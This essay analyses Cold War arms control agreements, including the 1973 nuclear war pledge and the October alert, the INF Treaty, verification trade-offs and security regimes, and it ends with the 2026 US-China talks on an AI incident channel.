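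The Soviet Union drafted the statement and the United States accepted it almost unchanged. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* argues that it hid the rivalry's central conflicts without resolving them and was bound to disappoint. The two sides did not agree on what kind of document it was. In *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*, Georgy Arbatov, the Soviet expert on America, described it in early 1973 as a set of legal principles. Kissinger called it a roadmap for a road that nobody was forced to travel.

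The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, signed in Washington on 22 June 1973, looked firmer than the germ weapons ban. It grew out of a Soviet proposal that the two powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. NATO relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, so American negotiators, with discreet help from a British diplomat, turned the proposal into a promise to prevent war in general. In the published text, *Agreement Between The United States of America and The U.S.S.R.*, Article I commits the parties to act so as "to avoid military confrontations". Article II commits them to refrain from threatening or using force "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security". Article IV requires them to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if a risk of nuclear war appears. Article VI exempts self-defence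 and existing obligations to allies.

Reporters noticed the agreement's gaps on the day it was signed. One pointed out that Moscow had not thought its invasion of Czechoslovakia endangered peace, and that Washington had felt the same about North Vietnam, so the qualifier in Article II was a large loophole. In *News Conference by Henry Kissinger*, Kissinger (1973) replied that a government that wanted an excuse for war would find one. He conceded that there was "nothing self enforcing" about the agreement and that it would mean nothing if the parties read it like sharp lawyers. Asked why it was not a treaty, he said it was a general statement of policy that required no particular action from the United States.

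The agreement soon became a tool of competition. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Fred Iklé warned Kissinger that Soviet diplomats had approached Britain about joining and might seek a UN resolution endorsing the text. Iklé suspected they wanted to isolate China.

### The alert of October 1973

On the night after the signing ceremony, Brezhnev kept Nixon up late in California to warn him that war might break out in the Middle East unless the superpowers pushed for negotiations. Nixon agreed that the matter was urgent but would not decide anything that evening. Kissinger noted that it was typical of the Soviets to spring such a subject on them (Burr, 2003, *The October War and U.S. Policy*).

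Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. Brezhnev had tried and failed to prevent the war, according to Quandt (2023), but supported his Arab allies once it began. Both superpowers flew in large quantities of arms. Kissinger went to Moscow and worked out a ceasefire, which the Security Council adopted on 22 October. He then gave Israeli leaders what Burr calls a "virtual green light" to violate it, and Israeli troops surrounded Egypt's Third Army.

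Brezhnev's next important letter reached the White House at 10 p.m. on 24 October. He proposed that the two countries send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. If Nixon refused, Brezhnev wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally" (Brezhnev, 1973, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*). Kissinger told Nixon's chief of staff that the Soviets were exploiting the Watergate scandal because they saw "a cripple facing impeachment".

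During the night Kissinger and Defence Secretary James Schlesinger raised American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness, to deter a Soviet intervention, according to the National Security Archive. Shortly before midnight the White House sent a message to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, to persuade him to withdraw his request for Soviet troops. Nixon's answer to Brezhnev did not reach the Soviet embassy until 5:40 a.m., according to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, seven hours and forty minutes after Brezhnev's letter arrived. The day before, Nixon had answered a Hotline message in 34 minutes, according to the notes to *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973).

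The delay is hard to reconcile with a duty to consult immediately. Nixon later wrote that words were not getting the American point across and that "we needed action, even the shock of a military alert". The Soviet ambassador heard about the alert on the radio before the White House called him.

Historians still disagree about how dangerous the night was. In *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, Radchenko (2018) uses newly opened Soviet records to argue that Moscow's behaviour was bad crisis management rather than a plan to undermine American influence. JTA reported that declassified CIA briefings suggest another trigger for the alert, a Soviet ship that American intelligence thought was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. If American leaders believed this, they had an even clearer duty to consult under Article IV. But Kissinger's telephone conversation that evening was about the letter and Soviet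 troops, so the ship was probably not the only reason for the alert.

Each government could still make a case that it had kept its word:

| Duty | American case | Soviet case |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid military confrontations | The alert was a precaution to stop a confrontation from starting | Moscow had proposed a joint force and in the end sent only observers |
| Refrain from threats of force that endanger peace | Washington was answering a threat, and Article VI protects self-defence and obligations to other countries | Troops would have enforced a Security Council resolution at Egypt's request |
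| Consult immediately | Nixon answered by morning and letters continued | Brezhnev's letter was itself a consultation and asked for an immediate reply |
| Seek no unilateral advantage | The airlift to Israel matched the Soviet one | Israel had gained ground after the ceasefire with American tolerance |

Some of these arguments are weak, especially the American one about consultation, but neither agreement provided a way to test them. JTA's *Kissinger U.S. Does Not Consider Itself in Confrontation with USSR* reports that Kissinger told reporters on 25 October that the United States did not consider itself in a confrontation, but warned that it would resist attempts to exploit détente. Two days later, in a *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon claimed to be scrupulously following the principle of joint cooperation. He quoted Brezhnev's threat back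 to him but, probably by mistake, wrote "act promptly with us" instead of "act jointly with us", which removed the Soviet offer of cooperation.

The ban on seeking unilateral advantage fared worst. Burr's documents show that Kissinger was convinced the war had put the United States in a "central position" in the Middle East and that the Soviets had been "defeated". He had no reason to regret this, and a Soviet leader in his position would surely have been just as pleased.

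### Grounds for consultation

The best defence of the 1973 agreement is that it gave each side a right to ask questions. On 25 October, Dobrynin advised Moscow to invoke Article IV and ask the reasons for the American alert (*From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin*, 1973). This would have let the Soviet government challenge the alert without making a threat of its own. But Dobrynin wanted to announce the request publicly, largely to counter the White House's claim that its firmness had stopped a Soviet intervention.

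Brezhnev's reply that day did not mention Article IV. He wrote that he had sent 70 observers to Egypt and was ready to work with an American group (Dobrynin 1973, *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*). Kissinger was plainly satisfied and said he had hoped for such a response but had not been sure of it. The Security Council voted 14–0 for a peacekeeping force with no troops from its five permanent members, which gave Moscow a way to drop the idea of sending its own troops.

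Burr credits détente with preventing a serious clash, and this seems right if détente means the habit of dealing with each other that Kissinger and Dobrynin had built up over several years. The agreement itself is harder to credit, because Johnson and Kosygin had exchanged twenty messages in 1967 without any treaty duty to consult. In June 1973 Kissinger had said the new agreement would have prevented an event like the Cuban missile crisis, though he added that nobody can easily show why something did not happen. Nixon later described Brezhnev's October letter as perhaps the most serious threat to relations since that crisis.

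## Which features separated the agreements that worked from those that failed

The Hotline, the naval rules, SALT I and the INF Treaty mostly did what the two governments wanted during the Cold War, while the germ weapons ban and the 1973 pledge on nuclear war did not. The table compares these agreements on nine features, though a historian could reasonably dispute several entries.

| | Hotline (1963) | Incidents at Sea (1972) | SALT I (1972) | INF (1987) | Germ weapons ban (1972) | Nuclear war pledge (1973) |
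|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harm avoided | War through misunderstanding | Collisions and shooting at sea | A costlier, more dangerous arms race | Nuclear strikes with minutes of warning | Spread of a cheap weapon of mass killing | A regional war that draws in both |
| Effect on the balance of power | None | Slight | Considerable | Considerable | Slight, in American eyes | Unclear |
| Equality of terms | Equal | Equal | Equal for defences, unequal for launchers | Equal limit, unequal cuts | Equal | Equal |
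| Precision of the rules | High for the equipment, low for its use | Fairly high | High, with gaps such as "heavy" | Very high | Low, because purpose decides | Very low |
| Ease of observing a breach | Easy | Easy | Easy for silos, submarines and radars | Fair, with inspectors | Very hard | Act visible, breach arguable |
| Time to respond to a breach | Ample | Seconds in an encounter, ample afterwards | Years | Months or more | Ample, once anyone knew | Hours |
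| Secrets exposed by checking | None | Hardly any | Few | Some | Many | None |
| Standing forum for complaints | None | Yearly naval review | Standing Consultative Commission | Special Verification Commission | None | None |
| Backing from the armed services | Mixed | Strong | Conditional on new weapons | Soviet generals opposed parts of it | Soviet military kept the weapons | Little sign either way |

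Every agreement addressed a harm that both sides shared, so a shared harm cannot explain why some held and others failed. It was probably still necessary, since neither government would have negotiated without one. Equal terms do not explain the difference either, although they mattered to Senator Jackson and other critics in the United States. Both agreements that failed had equal terms on paper, while both sides largely kept the Interim Agreement, which allowed the Soviet Union about 38 per cent more missile launchers.

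The two agreements that failed did so for different reasons. Outsiders could not see the conduct that the germ weapons ban prohibited. Everyone could see the American alert in October 1973, but nobody could show that it broke a rule, because the pledge did not define a military confrontation. To recognise a breach, a government needs both a clear rule and a way to observe the conduct. For example, if its sensors catch nine out of ten forbidden acts and the rules let it classify nine out of ten of those correctly, it recognises 81 per cent of breaches. If either figure falls to one in ten, it recognises at most 10 per cent, even if the other is perfect.

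After SALT I, satellites spotted both the SS-19 missile and the radar near Krasnoyarsk. Only the radar broke an exact rule, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach.

The agreements that limited ships or missiles each had a standing forum, and the failed agreements had none. A forum probably helps less than this pattern suggests, because officials need clear rules and some evidence before they have much to discuss. It also depends on governments wanting to use it. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the Standing Consultative Commission was particularly active under Carter, but its role shrank during Reagan's first term, when public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful talks harder. The commission's powers had not changed. Still, in its better years it cleared up false alarms, such as the one over launch-control silos in 1973, that might otherwise have become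 public quarrels.

Support from the armed services did not consistently separate the agreements that worked from those that failed. The navies wanted their agreement. The American Joint Chiefs accepted SALT I only after they and the Defense Department had insisted on a new submarine, a submarine-launched cruise missile, a missile defence site and MIRVs, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Soviet generals hated giving up the Oka missile, yet their crews destroyed every one. But when Yeltsin ordered an end to the germ weapons programme in 1992, his subordinates did not obey. American officers had watched the Okas being destroyed, but no foreigner got into the military laboratories. A leader can overrule unwilling officers more reliably when outsiders can see whether they comply.

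### Why states refuse inspectors

Although it matters a great deal that breaches are visible, states rarely give rivals enough access to prove that they are not building weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because of a transparency–security trade-off, in which the access that proves compliance also reveals other information. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Many scholars explain the shortage of arms control by the fear of secret cheating, but the paper finds this explanation incomplete, because a state can always prove its compliance by granting enough access.

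In their model, state A bargains with state B, which might arm. In each round, A either offers B a share of whatever they dispute or spends resources on a step of its own, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up. B accepts or rejects the offer, and may also invest in arms. The investment uses up resources and may fail, but if it succeeds, B can demand a larger share in every later round. Without a deal, B therefore invests, and A either tolerates this or reacts. Either way, they waste resources they could have divided.

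Under a deal, A offers B a better share in return for B not arming. B will comply only if A is likely enough to catch it cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. A will comply only if it has not learned so much from inspections that attacking or outbuilding B becomes more attractive than peace, which they call the security requirement.

A simplified example shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose B gains 10 from undetected cheating and loses 15 if caught. B gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of detection is at least 40 per cent, since 0.4 × 15 equals 0.6 × 10. A's satellites alone give a 20 per cent chance, so B must admit inspectors. Suppose also that every extra ten percentage points of detection gives A military information worth 2, and that A will break the deal once it has information worth more than 6. B can then safely allow up to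 30 extra points, so a deal can hold if the chance of detection is between 40 and 50 per cent.

If the same access exposes twice as much, B can allow only 15 extra points. Detection then reaches 35 per cent at most, which is too low for a deal. But if better satellites raise A's unaided chance to 40 per cent, the two sides need no inspectors.

If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible in the full model, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, A would see B start to cheat and could respond as it would have without a deal, so A would have lost nothing by trying. This assumes that A can respond as well during the deal as before it, which might not be true if it has closed its factories and dismissed its engineers.

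Arms control is rare, even by a generous count. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 agreements since 1713, including terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. That is fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, so their cases were important, though the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

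Their first case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal serious weapons work. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces or sites connected with his security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that he still had something to hide, and the misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

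The second case is the period between the world wars, when the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. This was possible because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. The same powers could not agree to limit armies and air forces. Conscripts can become soldiers quickly, and a factory that makes airliners can make bombers. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain would not admit them because the Admiralty feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had run. If France learned about this "bareness of the cupboard", as the navy minister called it, the French might stop believing Britain's promise to defend them.

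Coe and Vaynman found little evidence in the records of the naval conferences for the rival explanation that governments limited offensive weapons and kept defensive ones, which Jervis's theory might suggest. Governments discussed which weapons were offensive, but each tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

The 1963 nuclear test ban offers a cleaner comparison, because the same governments banned some tests of the same weapon and left out others at the same time. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect from afar. They left out underground tests, which instruments could not always tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted more inspections than the Soviet Union would accept, and Soviet negotiators called mandatory visits espionage. Yet in 1959 the Soviet Union had accepted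 inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect. It seems to have objected to what inspectors would see rather than to inspection itself.

The INF Treaty shows how limiting inspections can ease a severe trade-off between verifying an agreement and protecting military secrets. At first the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. As a treaty came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit American factories making stealth aircraft and advanced radars. Sceptics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have opened even a breakfast cereal plant to inspectors, and the CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all. The negotiators settled on limited visits and permanent monitoring at the gate of one factory on each side. An American laboratory had built a full-scale model of the monitoring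 system to test the equipment.

Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, Marshal Akhromeyev objected that foreigners would see the poor state of Soviet divisions in Europe and "all that shame". The political members outvoted him. The army was still as disorganised as before, but the leadership had decided that the embarrassment of letting foreigners see it was not a military risk.

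This is awkward for Coe and Vaynman's theory, which depends on how severe governments think the trade-off is. Researchers usually learn what governments thought from the negotiations whose outcome they want to explain, and a leader who wants an agreement may decide that the secrets matter less. The theory is most convincing where officials recorded their fears before anyone knew the outcome, as the Admiralty did. In 1951, the CIA also warned that thorough inspections would uncover more in the Soviet Union but give away more American secrets.

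Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the trade-off: better sensors, more open societies, and a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Satellites eased it for SALT I, and Coe and Vaynman hope better sensors could do the same elsewhere. A neutral inspector is harder to arrange, since the CIA infiltrated even United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

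Inspectors need less access when they can recognise a weapon on sight. An article in War on the Rocks illustrates this with an example from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A field of missile silos is large, fixed and unlike any civilian site, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and the building around it may contain commercial secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe classify technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

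| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery. Governments rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear fuel. Governments accept intrusive inspections | Modern biology, cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft since about 1970. Almost no agreements |

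Nuclear fuel shows why the second property matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's defences. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but not that they would learn about the West German army. The officials also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

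Talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979 show the opposite problem. The United States was developing the Space Shuttle, which could approach a satellite to repair it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the shuttle because it could also disable a satellite. The Americans refused but struggled to prove that they would never use it as a weapon. The talks produced no agreement, although the same two governments signed SALT II in June 1979.

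Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies and found that the group hardest to control had only one arms control agreement, the germ weapons ban, which nobody could verify. But a technology's group depends partly on government policy. In the early 1960s, both superpowers launched satellites and tested missiles with much the same rockets from similar pads. By about 1970 they kept their missiles in silos, and an analyst could tell them apart from satellite launchers. Governments that want an agreement can sometimes make their weapons easier to recognise.

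Politics also helped prevent verification of the germ weapons ban. The talks on a protocol broke down partly over export controls, as War on the Rocks points out. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which reports that in 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring mainly to protect its own biodefence work. The United States already knew about the Soviet cheating by then, but it valued its secrets more than the chance to inspect Russia's laboratories.

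### Whether rivals limit only what they do not need

A sceptic could accept all this and still think arms control is bound to fail. The strategist Colin Gray argued this in his 1992 book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) takes up his case and mocks the idea that hostile governments will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". It adds that Washington tends to observe agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the arms control process.

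Much of the record supports the sceptics. The Hotline didn't require either side to give anything up. The United States renounced germ weapons that it considered nearly useless, while the Soviet Union wanted them and secretly kept them. Both sides wanted missiles with several warheads and failed to ban them, though they did ban interceptors with several independently guided warheads, which neither had.

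Jervis adds two reasons to doubt the value of measures against accidental war. He found it hard to name a single war that both sides would have wanted to call off as soon as it began. Wars mostly come from political conflict, and a hotline does not settle a dispute over territory. He also thought that the measures' success would limit itself, because leaders who came to believe that crises were safe would provoke more of them.

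But a measure can matter greatly without changing the balance of power. Suppose, for illustration, that a direct line lowers the chance of nuclear war from 1 per cent a year to 0.9 per cent. Over the 28 years from 1963 to 1991, the chance of avoiding such a war would rise from about 75 to 78 per cent. No one knows the true figures, but with hundreds of millions of lives at stake, even a small reduction would be worth far more than a few teleprinters cost.

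The INF Treaty is harder for the sceptics to explain. The Soviet defence minister's anger over the Oka, and NATO's readiness to face mass protests over its own missiles, suggest that both sides considered these weapons important. Sceptics can reply that Moscow gave up little, because Soviet strategic missiles could still reach every target the SS-20s had covered. But this was equally true in 1983, when the Soviet Union walked out of the talks rather than accept a deal that required it to give up less.

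The battleship is another counterexample, since navies still measured their strength in battleships when the 1922 treaty limited them. Sceptics could answer that governments give up even valuable weapons once they no longer consider them critical. But if the only evidence that a government no longer considered a weapon critical is that it signed the treaty, no treaty could count against the theory.

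A treaty can have several purposes, though the sceptics also assume it has only one. The historian John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), distinguishes three: disarmament, stability and advantage. He argues that the Nixon administration pursued more than one in the ABM Treaty. A government may therefore limit something important because it expects to do well in what remains legal.

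This comparison supports only tentative conclusions. Nine features, each either present or absent, can combine in 512 (2⁹) ways, and six agreements cover at most six of them. Features also tend to occur together. For instance, the treaties that limited large weapons had both precise rules and a forum, so their success cannot show which mattered more.

Governments also choose what to sign. They avoid agreements they expect the other side to break, and they readily sign those that require what they would have done anyway, as the United States did with the germ weapons ban. A list of signed agreements also leaves out proposals that failed, such as the MIRV bans of 1970. The test ban and the anti-satellite talks are useful because in each case the same governments agreed on one subject and failed to agree on another at about the same time. The difference in what they could observe fits the outcome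 in both cases.

### Parity and leaders

Governments have to want an agreement before its design matters. Weisiger (2024) makes this point about arms control today in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, as experts tend to discuss how to verify a treaty before asking why rivals would negotiate at all. Two common explanations for why Cold War rivals negotiated are that they had become roughly equal and that new leaders had come to power.

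The Soviet Union rejected Johnson's freeze in 1964 and accepted SALT I after catching up. This contrast is the usual evidence that parity mattered, but Coe and Vaynman use it to show the importance of satellites. The Americans had wanted extensive inspections in 1964, though some of them privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves, and by SALT I they could count launchers from space. Vaynman and Volpe use the same contrast to show that missiles had become easier to tell from space rockets. All three changes happened in the same few years, so the contrast cannot show which was decisive. But parity was probably necessary for limits on strategic arms, because better satellites would not have removed the Soviet objection to permanent inferiority.

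Some agreements worked without parity. The American navy was clearly stronger than the Soviet navy when the two agreed on rules of conduct in 1972, and the Soviet Union had far more intermediate-range missiles than the United States when they signed the INF Treaty in 1987. Parity seems to matter when an agreement fixes the numbers of the weapons on which each side's survival depends, because a weaker party that signs gives up its chance to catch up.

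Leaders explain the INF Treaty better than the nuclear balance does. The overall balance did not change much between the Soviet walkout of 1983 and the signing in 1987, but the Soviet leader did. Writing in 1991, Jervis attributed the success of arms control in those years more to changes inside the Soviet Union than to technology, clever ideas or shifts in power. That is convincing for the late 1980s. But Brezhnev signed SALT I despite liberalising very little, so a rival does not always have to reform first.

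In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues more broadly that political upheaval in one country makes its rival less sure of its earlier beliefs, and that this uncertainty can be enough for an agreement even without trust. Suppose a deal with inspectors is worth 4 if the rival is honest and −2 if it tries to cheat. A government that thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to cheat expects 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 2, or −1.4, and refuses. If the rival gets a new leader and the estimate falls to 50 per cent, the expected value rises to 1. Without inspectors, a deal with a cheating rival might be worth −10 instead of −2, and the expected value at 50 per cent would be −3. Uncertainty therefore makes governments more willing to take a risk, but only with strong monitoring.

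The INF talks fit this account. On 10 September 1987, three months before the signing, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what the Iran–Contra scandal meant for American policy.

The theory does not fit the years just before well. Soviet leaders died in November 1982 and February 1984, but neither change of leader brought an INF treaty. Vaynman claims only that such changes make agreements more likely on average, so two exceptions do not refute her. But they suggest that it matters who the new leader is, which is closer to Jervis's view. SALT I also fits the theory imperfectly, because the two sides distrusted each other but relied on satellites instead of inspectors.

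### Whether the superpowers had a security regime

In a security regime, states restrain themselves because they expect others to do the same. Of Jervis's four conditions for such a regime, only one held throughout the period: both governments thought a major war would be ruinous. Another condition, that both sides accept the world as it was, was not met. *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons* describes Kissinger's success in excluding the Soviet Union from Middle East diplomacy in 1973 as the first and clearest sign that American leaders had not accepted it as a political equal. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, many in Washington took it as proof that Moscow sought safety in expansion. Each side's belief that the other valued mutual security had grown by 1972, was very weak by 1983, and recovered under Gorbachev.

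By this standard the superpowers had no general security regime, at least before the late 1980s. Yet the naval agreement and the ABM Treaty stayed in force through 1983, when most of Jervis's conditions were absent. His conditions may be necessary for a system like the Concert of Europe, which managed all of great-power politics, but not for a narrower set of rules.

Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, agrees that no overall regime governed the relationship, but finds narrower regimes whose rules constrained both sides in particular areas. He examines five nuclear subjects: the weapons' destructive power, control over them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of deterrent forces. The two governments learned to different degrees in each. Their learning helped shape the rules, and the rules in turn helped them learn.

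The learning was slow and uneven. In 1965 a Soviet general named Talensky wrote that no illusion was more dangerous than the idea that nuclear war could still serve politics. Another officer, Rybkin, warned that ruling out victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament". Twenty years later Gorbachev joined Reagan in declaring that a nuclear war could not be won.

Rivals can learn from each other without a regime, though. Nye mentions in a note that the US Air Force decided it might be safe to base rail-mobile missiles in garrisons after seeing the Soviet Union do it, without any rule or shared expectation. It is also hard to tell learning from a response to changed circumstances, as with the Soviet decision to stop building missile defences.

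Condoleezza Rice, later the US secretary of state, applied the idea of a security regime to SALT in a 1986 paper, which Nye cites as "SALT as a Limited Security Regime". It became a book chapter in 1988 under the title "SALT and the Search for a Security Regime", which suits the history better. The two governments had a common forum, protected each other's satellites and kept negotiating after the first agreement expired, which looks like an attempt to build lasting expectations. But they never agreed on what restraint meant for new weapons such as the SS-19.

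Realists can explain the same restraint more simply. Each side could destroy the other, so both were careful, and the agreements merely recorded that caution. Jervis took a similar view in 1982 and still held it in 1985. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, also explains the talks by the two powers' interests, but he argues that the search for stability is not enough to account for them, because both powers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics.

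Deterrence explains why neither side attacked and why each could tolerate cheating by the other, but not why some agreements held and others failed. Nuclear deterrence was as strong for the germ weapons ban as for the ABM Treaty, yet the Soviet Union broke the ban from the start and mostly kept the treaty. How precise the rules were, how visible breaches were, and how much each government valued the weapon can explain the different outcomes.

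In *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons*, Weber tries to combine the two positions. He argues that deterrence changed the international system by giving the superpowers a function no other state shared, "joint custodianship", and that they could therefore cooperate more than realists expect. In 1990 he predicted that a new détente would achieve more than the one in the 1970s. The strategic arms cuts of the following years supported this prediction, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so his theory never got a fair test between two equal custodians.

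Nye's position fits the evidence best, if we don't call every agreement a regime. The Hotline doesn't qualify because it required no restraint, and the germ weapons ban doesn't because one side showed none. The naval rules qualify for as long as both navies gave up harassment that their governments had found useful. The ABM Treaty probably qualifies too, although it required both sides to give up less. So do the unratified SALT II limits, which each government mostly observed on condition that the other did too, until Reagan renounced them.

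## The US–China channel for AI incidents agreed in 2026

On 25 September 2026 the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, along with a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. Like the Hotline, the channel doesn't limit anything either side wants to build, so judging by the Cold War record, it should have been easy to agree on. Yet the agreement came more than two years after the two governments' first official talks on AI, and each government has published only one sentence about the channel.

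### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments decided in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. One problem was that the Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as a mismatch.

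Each side probably chose its delegation to suit its own idea of what the talks were for. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated them as one pillar of its overall relationship with the United States, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The difference matters because a government that values talks as a sign of good relations may suspend them to signal that relations have worsened.

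Later in 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks led to no similar agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that neither the talks nor Center's post at the State Department continued after the change of president in Washington.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in reviving the talks. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic, an American AI company, released a model called Mythos that was far better at cyberattacks than earlier ones. Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals, and they quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Cuban missile crisis had similarly prompted Washington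 and Moscow to set up the Hotline. On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Few details followed, but Reuters reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side at a first meeting in September. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to agree on definitions for only some basic terms, such as "frontier model", which refers to one of the most advanced AI models (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

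That meeting took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the discussion left out American export controls on AI chips and that Beijing had not yet accepted the proposal. The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contained only one sentence about AI. Leaving out export controls was sensible, because a dispute over them could have delayed the incident channel, as the dispute over missile defence delayed the INF Treaty.

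Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and at first the summit seemed to have ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its list of results late on the last night, and China published its own the next day.

### Two texts

The two governments published separate texts, not a joint document. The American wording is in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese wording is in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both, which are nearly identical.

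| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence." Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Most people in the field use the term for a machine far more capable than any human, so an official who read "SI incident" that way might conclude that an accident with an ordinary model did not qualify.

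The other differences are small. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments apparently counted the one in New York as the first.

More importantly, both texts contain almost nothing about how the channel would work. The Hotline memorandum was also very short, but both governments signed it and settled the technical details and costs. The Hotline carried its first message 71 days after the signing. The 71st day after the White House announcement was 5 December 2026, and neither text includes a date for opening the AI channel.

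### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. They would also have a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He warned his audience to have "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

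Exchanging test methods would require more openness than sending alerts. A good test for dangerous abilities shows what its designers are worried about, and may show what their own models can do. The exchange would also benefit both sides, since each would be safer if the other recognized that a model was dangerous before releasing it.

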